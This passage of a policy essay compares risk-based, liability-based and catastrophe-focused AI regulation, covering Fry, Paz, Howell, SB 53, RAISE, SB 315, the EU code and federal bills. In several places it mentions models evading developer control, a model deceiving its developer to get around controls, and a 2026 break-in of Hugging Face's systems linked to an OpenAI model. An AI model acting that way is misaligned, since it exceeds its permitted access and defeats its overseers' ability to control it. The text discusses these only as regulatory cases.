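Access Now's later position is close to this. Its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal a "workable framework" that needed significant changes. Access Now has also written that the reason to identify risks is "to better protect our rights". According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, 115 organisations then asked legislators for a more flexible approach to risk. By then,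 most campaigners were trying to improve the risk-based law.

Rights language can also hide political choices. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the common view that the EU's AI rules are fundamentally about rights. They attribute the rules to Europe's culture, politics and history, and doubt that valuing rights is reason enough for other countries to copy them.

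### Whose risks get onto the list

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that risk categories can reproduce inequality. The paper is a conceptual analysis of the AI Act and Australian policy, and draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black. Black points out that to call something a risk is already to judge it undesirable. Regulators must also compare dangers that have no common scale, such as poverty and the loss of wildlife. Fry adds that people draw on their own experience when they make these judgements, so they may overlook harms that mostly affect marginalised groups.

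One of Fry's examples is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. The results could influence how employers see job applicants, but the search engine isn't hiring software, so the Act's high-risk rules for employment would not cover it.

This is a real gap, but it doesn't show that the categories as a whole favour the powerful. Annex III also covers welfare benefits, policing and migration, where poor people and minorities often have the most to lose. Fry acknowledges there is little empirical evidence so far because governments have barely begun to use the model. Ebers made a similar complaint about unexplained categories and asked for better evidence, whereas Fry wants regulators to involve the people affected. Both are needed here, because researchers could measure how much image searches influence employers but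 can't settle how seriously the law should take the insult.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about what American policymakers notice. The researchers found 31 official AI committees across all 50 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it discussed benefits, and separately risks, in each of nine areas, such as health and education. On government services, the reports scored a total of 30 out of 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and on agriculture they mentioned no risks.

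The researchers also compared the reports with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 35% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

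The reports rarely considered slowing or refusing AI adoption, which fits Kaminski's first objection. They also tended to treat bias as a fault in a particular model that a risk assessment could catch, with little attention to inequality in policing or housing. They neglected some of the harms that are hardest to measure, such as the loss of human agency.

The results fit her argument less well on discrimination, which the reports mentioned about as often as the research did. The reports' optimism also has a simpler explanation, which is that committees like these would probably have favoured AI whatever vocabulary they used. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motivation, and in New Jersey 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups. The comparison with research is also a little unfair, because the catalogue consists of documents written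 to classify risks.

### Harms that emerge from combinations

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, December 2025), a white paper, argues that AI harms often emerge from interactions between programs, companies, users and the regulations themselves, so officials can't list or predict them one by one. Paz imagines companies that avoid strict rules on hiring software by splitting the work between a pre-filter, a recommendation tool and human reviewers. Auditors find nothing wrong with any single part, but the whole process still discriminates.

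Suppose there are three steps, and at each one the women's pass rate is 92 percent of the men's:

- Each step alone: 92%, which passes the American four-fifths rule
- All three steps: 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 78%, which fails it

The discrimination does come from the combination, but anyone who tests the whole process can predict it with simple arithmetic. The example therefore supports testing complete hiring processes rather than giving up on prediction. Splitting up the program would also be less useful under the AI Act than Paz suggests, because Annex III covers pre-filters too. Paz says that people have seen this pattern repeatedly, but gives no data or real case.

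Other parts of the scenario are harder to test in advance. Small companies may leave the market because they can't afford to comply, which would give the largest companies more power. Paz recommends that regulators simulate such effects, treat new rules as provisional and revise them as evidence comes in. This is sensible, although a simulation still estimates what is likely to happen. Paz also accepts that risk assessment is useful in limited contexts.

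An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a similar criticism of checking one component at a time. After Hurricane Katrina, the focus on broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, an AI company may filter its chatbot's output but miss the effect of very long conversations, which can weaken the chatbot's safety training.

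The essay proposes that governments map the whole system around a harm, organisations using AI assess their particular uses, and outside experts help choose the remedies. These changes would also address part of Kaminski's criticism, because companies would no longer be the only judges of the risks they create.

### Narrow rules for unknown outcomes

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the free-market think tank AEI, Howell (2024) shares Paz's doubts about prediction but draws a very different conclusion. She argues that risk management suits older software built for precision, while generative AI produces endlessly varied outputs and is used in social settings that nobody fully understands. Companies can't estimate the probability of an outcome they have never thought of, so no risk assessment can prevent it.

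Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology. She wants rules for specific uses instead of general duties to manage risk, and ways to compensate people who are harmed. She suggests that insurance could be more constructive than regulation that relies on knowledge nobody has.

She is right that a demand to list every risk of a general-purpose chatbot will produce many pages of guesswork. Her argument counts against expecting a complete list, even from a strong public regulator. But many AI harms, such as biased hiring, are already known, and her argument doesn't count against requiring tests for them. Narrow rules also require some foresight, since legislators have to choose which uses to cover. Annex III already lists uses, and its critics complain about what it leaves out.

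Insurance has the same problem. The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* reports that insurers have little historical data on AI losses and can't fully see how companies manage their tools, so they hesitate to offer high coverage limits, and premiums may be too expensive for small firms. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, which would give insurers much of the evidence that risk regulators also need. Until insurers have that evidence, they can refuse to cover AI, leaving victims with only what the responsible company can pay.

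## The case for separate rules on catastrophic risk

Insurance and damages both fail when a loss is larger than anyone can pay. If an AI model helped somebody release a lethal virus, the developer would go bankrupt before it had compensated every family, and compensation would not undo the deaths. Some lawmakers therefore want separate rules for frontier models. These rules would aim to prevent a few extreme disasters and leave other AI harms to other laws.

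Such disasters are also hard to undo. A manufacturer can recall a toy with a loose battery, but a person who has learned from a model how to grow a dangerous virus still knows how after the developer fixes the model. Thieves who steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can copy them as often as they like.

Howell's objection that nobody can list every risk of a chatbot is weaker here, because a law on catastrophe needs only a short list. The legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's frontier AI law, mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so strict rules for those companies need not burden anyone else.

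This argument is weakest on evidence, because no AI model has yet caused a disaster on this scale. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose advice the legislature cites, replies in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. That is true, but physicists understood nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands AI models.

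Supporters now also point to the hacking incidents of summer 2026. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents show that developers can lose control of their models. But breaking into a software company's systems falls far short of killing thousands of people, and the letter includes no estimate of how likely deaths on that scale are.

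### Three states, one definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. It was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

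The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE text from the New York State Senate (2026) and with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Or property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
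| Required likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" risk | "Foreseeable and material" risk | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| Causes that count | Three listed causes | Same three | Same three |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
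| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks from 2028 |

The three definitions of catastrophic risk are almost word for word the same. The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident, and the developer's work on the model or use of it must "materially contribute" to them. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
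- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The laws also exclude risks from a model's answer if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

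These causes are narrower than they first look. All three definitions cover the theft of $2 billion from a bank by an unsupervised AI agent. They probably don't cover the same theft if a criminal gang closely directs the agent, because it then has human supervision and stays under its user's control. This gap is odd, since the laws' drafters worried about malicious use as well as malfunctions.

The word "material" is also open to interpretation. None of the laws sets a minimum probability, so a developer has to decide whether a very small chance of a very large disaster is material.

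### What developers have to do

The three statutes name outcomes, as AIDA did, but risk triggers their main duties. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides when a model is too risky, and protects the weights from theft. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it normally has to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

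Each developer chooses its own danger threshold, so the law exposes a more cautious company to greater legal risk. One company might promise extra safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through four of the ten steps in making a nerve agent, while a competitor sets its threshold at nine. If both release models that can guide a beginner through six steps, and neither adds the safeguards, only the first company has broken its own framework and can be fined for it.

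AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication at least lets outsiders see that one company's limit is four steps and another's is nine. But no state official can order the second company to lower its limit, which is why the coalition that wrote to the Senate wants the government to set binding standards. A bill before a New York State Senate committee in May 2026 would add minimum standards for the frameworks.

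Illinois will require audits by someone with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor will see unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework's limits are sensible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement starts.

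The duty to report incidents depends mostly on harm. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The one important exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so unless it met that exception, OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under these definitions. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm. That draft's definition would be much better suited to a law meant to give early warning, although it left out deception by the model.

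### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths or level of damage. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or the harm they do, or could foreseeably do, to fundamental rights, public security, people's health and safety, or society as a whole. These effects must be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the models.

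Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* explains that the Act's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and that the Commission can also designate models below it case by case. Developers of models in either group must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Every developer that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks:

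- **Weapons:** the model makes it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or to cause accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

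The American laws cover versions of the first three but not manipulation. If a model helped a foreign government swing an election with millions of personalised lies, it might cause no deaths or property damage, in which case the state definitions would not apply. A signatory to the EU code must consider this danger in advance. It must also look for systemic risks outside the four, such as threats to fundamental rights, which reduces the chance that a developer overlooks a new danger.

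The code also resembles the American laws in letting signatories write their own safety frameworks and decide what level of risk is acceptable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around this method. But the Commission has much stronger powers than the states. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2 percent of revenue. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing.

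### What the government must show to block a model

None of the three state laws lets an official block a model for being dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement is mainly about the company's owners, offices and contact people.

Federal lawmakers want to go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to a draft of the Great American AI Act published seven weeks earlier. Obernolte's office called the bill "risk-based" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. But it would also have overridden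 new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to FAI, a think tank that supported it.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and other lawmakers have proposed two more. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft. Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer so far.

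Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As of 5 December 2026, none has become law.

Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. It would give the government a much weaker power.

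| Proposal | Starting position | What the government must show to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | It can withhold approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Release allowed | The model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release allowed | The model is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Release allowed | A court must find an imminent catastrophic risk |

These differences matter most when the evidence is incomplete. Imagine that a new model gives beginners real help with some steps in making a deadly virus, but testers can't tell whether beginners could complete the rest. Nobody knows of any group planning an attack.

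Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer had done more tests. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE proposals, officials would have to conclude that the model was dangerous, and they might reasonably do so from the partial results. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that the catastrophic risk was imminent. A sympathetic judge might accept that the risk would begin on release, but the developer could reply that an attack with no known attacker is not imminent. AIDA's power to stop a system's use had a similar weakness because it required a serious risk of imminent harm.

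Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's business interests won out over its stated safety concerns. He says the company's draft bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is plausible because the administration already runs something close to the approval system that the MONITOR Act would write into law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but that would not change the test for blocking a model.

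A demanding test for blocking a model can help prevent mistaken blocks, which could cost a company months of sales and deprive users of a valuable model. It can also make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But a law can guard against both problems by letting a judge review the evidence of danger. It doesn't have to make the government wait until the danger is imminent, which in the case of a virus may be too late.

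The MONITOR Act has the opposite problem because it would make every advanced model wait for approval, including harmless ones. The length of the wait would depend on how many skilled evaluators the government could hire. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not satisfy the coalition that wrote to the Senate.

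The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which should make officials less dependent on what developers choose to tell them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in a field where new frontier models come out every few months.

The SAFE draft also contains a clause that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could probably have used such a clause to seek damages from OpenAI without proving that anyone intended the break-in. The clause would help address Weil's worry that an agent could do something criminal and nobody would be liable. The draft is both risk-based and harm-based, because its evaluations would apply before harm occurs and its liability clause would apply afterward.

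### Is the threshold too high?

Critics of the state laws object that a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion leaves out serious harms that are already happening. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 does not focus on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* pokes fun at legislators for worrying about a "semi-sentient" model that evades its developer's control. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone.

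Defenders reply that a high threshold reserves strong government powers for extreme cases. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad frontier category would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. The three statutes also leave people's existing rights and remedies in place, so a mother whose son died after using a chatbot can still sue its maker even if the death doesn't count as a catastrophe.

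The exact number is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold in New York's original law as 100 deaths or $1 billion. The legislature did not explain in SB 53's findings why it chose 50.

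But the number matters less for weapons than it would seem from the argument. A developer can't tell in advance whether a virus made with its model's help would kill 40 people or 40,000, so it would need much the same safeguards whether the threshold was 10 deaths or 50.

For many everyday harms, other parts of the definition matter more than the threshold. Suppose a chatbot encourages 60 teenagers to kill themselves, in separate conversations over a year. The death toll is already above the threshold, so lowering the threshold to 10 would make no difference. But the deaths probably don't come from a single incident, and encouraging suicide is not one of the listed causes unless a court treats it as unsupervised murder. Similarly, System A, the program that approves bank transfers, loses $10 million a year, which would pass $1 billion after 100 years, but in 100,000 separate incidents. The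 Great American AI Act draft did not require a single incident, so it could have counted losses that build up gradually, if they met the rest of its definition.

The defenders' argument for a high threshold is strongest when a law lets the government block a model, because a government that could stop a release over any foreseeable injury could stop almost any release. The argument is much weaker for the state laws, which mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Reporting an accident that injured 20 people would take a developer very little effort. Legislators could keep a high threshold for blocking models and set a lower one for reporting.

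The threshold for computing power may need changing sooner. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train models could build an equally dangerous one with fewer than 10^26 operations, and none of the three laws would cover it. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem, accepting in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

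## The case for combining liability and risk regulation

Most dangerous industries answer to both regulators and courts. Car makers must meet federal safety standards before they sell a car, and they can still face lawsuits after a crash. Supporters of combining regulation and liability want the same for AI. They have to decide which dangers each should handle, and whether a company that satisfies the regulator should get any protection in court.

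### Shavell's four factors

The usual starting point is an economic analysis, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983). It identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better.

Whether liability or regulation works better depends partly on who knows more about the danger. A company that understands its product better than officials do can choose sensible precautions if it expects to pay for the damage. Officials who know less will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. But sometimes officials know more, for example when a danger shows up only in large medical studies that no single company would fund.

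For liability to deter fully, the company must also be able to pay the damages. A company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so if it risks causing a $1 trillion loss, liability gives it only a twentieth of the proper incentive to be careful. A safety rule applies whether or not the company could afford the damages.

Liability also deters companies less when they expect to escape lawsuits because victims don't know who harmed them or have each lost too little to sue. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the company has a quarter of the incentive to prevent harm.

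The last factor is administrative cost. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators usually check compliance whether or not anyone has been hurt. If 10 of 1,000 companies have an accident in a year, courts examine the precautions of at most 10, while a regulator has to inspect enough of the 1,000 to get the rest to comply.

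Knowledge and cost usually favour liability, and the other two factors usually favour regulation. Shavell concluded that current practice is broadly sensible, because courts mainly deal with ordinary accidents while regulators control many large hazards to health and the environment.

AI products differ widely on these factors:

| | Hiring program | Companion chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
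| Who knows more? | The developer, if it combines employers' data | The developer, which has the conversations | The developer on the model, governments on some weapons |
| Can the company pay? | Usually | Large companies can, small ones often can't | Not for a catastrophe |
| Will victims sue? | Rarely, since few know they were harmed | Often after a death, rarely over emotional dependence | Only if they can trace the harm to the model |
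| Is regulation cheap? | Yes, one test can cover many employers | Less so, with many small apps | Yes, there are few developers |

The small chance of a lawsuit is a strong reason to regulate the hiring program, though some applicants do sue. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let older job applicants pursue a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. But the man who started the case had applied for more than 100 jobs, and few rejected applicants are that persistent.

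Companion chatbots need both liability and risk regulation. A California law signed in September 2026, known as Adam's Law, makes their operators assess the risks to child users and submit to independent child safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other American state requires either. The 2025 law that Adam's Law amends also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

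With frontier models, liability loses much of its usual advantage over risk regulation. Developers know more than officials, but neither knows how likely a catastrophe is, and there are so few developers that a regulator can inspect them all.

### Why both can work better than one

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) explains mathematically why combining liability and regulation usually works better than using either alone. In the model, the regulator can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, and companies don't pay for all the harm they cause.

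Suppose two developers sell similar chatbots, but only their private data reveals that one has far more vulnerable users. Each can skip safety testing, do basic testing for $1 million or do thorough testing for $3 million.

| Testing | Expected harm from the safer chatbot | Expected harm from the riskier chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $20 million |
| Basic | $1 million | $14 million |
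| Thorough | $0.5 million | $2 million |

Suppose also that victims recover 30 percent of their losses. Counting both testing and harm, the total cost to society is:

- **Liability alone:** $9 million. The safer chatbot's developer does no testing, because it expects to pay $1.2 million in damages without tests and $1.3 million in total with basic ones. The other developer tests thoroughly.
- **Regulation alone:** $8.5 million. The best single rule makes both test thoroughly, which is excessive for the safer chatbot.
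- **Both:** $7 million. The regulator requires basic testing, and the threat of lawsuits persuades the riskier chatbot's developer to test thoroughly.

The regulator can therefore set a lower standard when liability also gives developers a reason to reduce risk. But this fails if victims rarely sue. If they recovered only 5 percent of their losses, the riskier chatbot's developer would stop at basic testing and the total would rise to $17 million. Regulators should be strict about products like the hiring program, even where a lighter rule seems sufficient in theory.

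### How the two systems can be joined

A court can use a breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness. In most American states, breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself if legislators meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. If a chatbot operator skips a risk assessment that such a statute requires and a child gets hurt, the parents may not have to argue about what counts as reasonable care, but they still have to show that the assessment would have prevented the injury. Similarly, under the EU's new product liability rules, a breach of mandatory safety requirements can create a presumption that the product was defective.

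Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks. If courts treated any breach of a framework as negligence, the most cautious developers would risk lawsuits as well as fines for breaking promises that others never made. A court could avoid this by judging a developer against what a reasonable developer would have promised.

Following the rules can also help the defendant, to very different degrees.

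| Effect of compliance | Example |
|---|---|
| Usually no defence, only evidence of care | US car safety standards |
| A defence if the rules themselves caused the defect | The EU's new Product Liability Directive |
| A presumption of reasonable care | Colorado's AI Act as passed in 2024 |
| A nearly complete defence | Michigan's law on approved medicines, 1996 to 2024 |

The rule for cars has exceptions. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim over a 1987 car without a driver's airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between safety devices. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the Colorado Act the "signature legislation" on biased automated decisions, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. A full shield can deny victims compensation. Under Michigan's defence, patients generally couldn't sue over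 the painkiller Vioxx, while patients elsewhere shared a $4.85 billion settlement.

The best argument for letting companies use regulatory compliance as a defence is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (*Litigation and Regulation*, 2009) argue that fear of a wrong verdict can keep careful companies out of useful businesses. In their view, compliance with good safety standards should sometimes prevent lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalties.

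Letting regulatory compliance block lawsuits makes sense when a competent regulator has studied the particular danger. It makes much less sense for a hiring program whose provider does its own conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act. If that assessment blocked lawsuits, the provider could in effect grant itself immunity.

Compulsory insurance helps when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Almost every American state requires it of drivers. Insurers can also charge careless developers more. But they pay only up to the policy's limit, and many don't yet want to sell much cover for AI.

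Accident findings can also improve the rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every plane crash but can't write regulations, so it sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. An equally independent investigator of AI accidents could tell regulators when their own rules had failed.

### Scherer's certification proposal

The lawyer Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, worked out a detailed combination before most of today's AI laws existed. He called his proposed statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, or AIDA, but it has no connection with the later Canadian bill. It would work as follows:

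1. A new agency of AI specialists publishes safety standards, covering matters such as physical harm and human control.
2. A developer that wants a certificate tests its system in a closed environment and gives the agency the results and complete source code.
3. The agency runs its own tests. It can certify the system for all uses or only for some.
4. If a certified system hurts someone, the victim has to prove negligence. If an uncertified system does, everyone who developed, sold or operated it is strictly liable, and the victim can collect the full damages from any of them.

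Uncertified systems would remain legal because Scherer feared that a power to ban them would stifle innovation. If everyone responsible for a certified system went bankrupt, a victim who had won in court could claim the unpaid damages from a public fund.

Developers could have a strong incentive to apply for a certificate. If courts allowed claims for purely financial losses, a certificate would probably save the developer of System A, the bank transfer program, $9.5 million a year in strict liability. But the customers would then bear those losses themselves.

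The incentive to get a certificate is much weaker for a developer whose model might cause a trillion-dollar disaster. The disaster would bankrupt the developer under either liability rule, so it could choose to go without one. Scherer accepts that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, an approval system like the one for new medicines might be necessary.

Scherer's proposed testing rules are also dated. He suggested that they might forbid testing on networked computers, but many of today's AI agents work online, and testing them offline would miss much of what they can do. Certification would also have to keep up with models that change every few months. He proposed a faster procedure for new versions, modelled on the approval of generic drugs.

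He also wanted the agency to publish a report, like the NTSB's, whenever someone won a negligence suit over a certified design. Publishing reports is a good idea, but most lawsuits settle, as the *Garcia* chatbot case did, and a similar settlement over a certified chatbot would produce no report. The agency should investigate serious accidents whether or not anyone wins in court.

California considered offering more protection from liability than Scherer proposed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an early version of a bill, SB 813, would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. Under Scherer's proposal, a public agency would certify AI, and victims could still sue for negligence.

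The governor signed a different version on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the signed version as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems, and the office's summary doesn't mention immunity.

### When one system weakens the other

General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Federal regulators considered investigating the cars in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times.

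In 2010 a Georgia nurse, Brooke Melton, died in one of these cars, and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyers compared old and new switches and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. GM began a recall in 2014 that grew to about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

If compliance with federal standards had blocked the Meltons' lawsuit, the defect might have stayed hidden longer. This is the best reason to be wary of full compliance defences for AI, where regulators are newer and know less about the products.

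But the same case shows how liability can harm safety. An internal investigation found that some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. AI developers have the same reason to avoid damaging evidence, as Ramakrishnan fears. If they do, regulators will have less evidence too.

Aviation law offers a partial solution. Litigants can't use the NTSB's report on the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can usually use its investigators' factual findings. A law on AI incidents could similarly keep an agency's conclusions out of court while giving victims access to the underlying logs. It shouldn't protect the logs, because then a developer could hide evidence by reporting it.

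### What liability added for small planes

Small planes provide unusually good evidence about combining liability and risk regulation. The FAA has to certify each design, but certification doesn't generally prevent lawsuits. American manufacturers built about 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993, and they blamed much of the collapse on liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then blocked most claims against manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old, while FAA regulation continued as before.

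In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this cut-off to measure how accidents and pilots' behaviour changed when planes became exempt. The end of manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by roughly 14 percent. Owners flew less at night, and pilots took more precautions, such as filing flight plans. The researchers concluded that the prospect of compensation had made pilots and owners less careful.

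This striking result doesn't show that lawsuits fail to make products safer. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability leads to better new designs. The result also depends on how much control the user has. An employer that runs an AI agent is a bit like a pilot, and might supervise the agent more closely if it couldn't pass the blame to the developer. A rejected job applicant is more like a person on the ground, who can't make the flight any safer. Congress seems to have recognized this difference, since the 1994 Act still lets people on the ground sue.

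### The dispute over immunity in 2026

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that a developer would have had to publish a safety plan, and would have lost its protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that this approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

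Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professor Gabriel Weil said that developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. He was right, and the threshold made things worse, because a careless developer could have been liable for an accident that killed 20 people but not for one that killed 200. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which leaves victims' existing rights in place.

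The dispute reached Congress in September, when Treasury Secretary Bessent urged lawmakers not to give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). Bracken mentions OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill but doesn't identify any lab that has proposed federal immunity from damages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. That request presumably concerned competition law, since rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

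In *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Pringle (2026) quotes what Bessent said a week later about labs that warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction: "They can slow down any time they want to." Bessent was right to refuse a blank cheque, but extinction is the danger for which liability works worst, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

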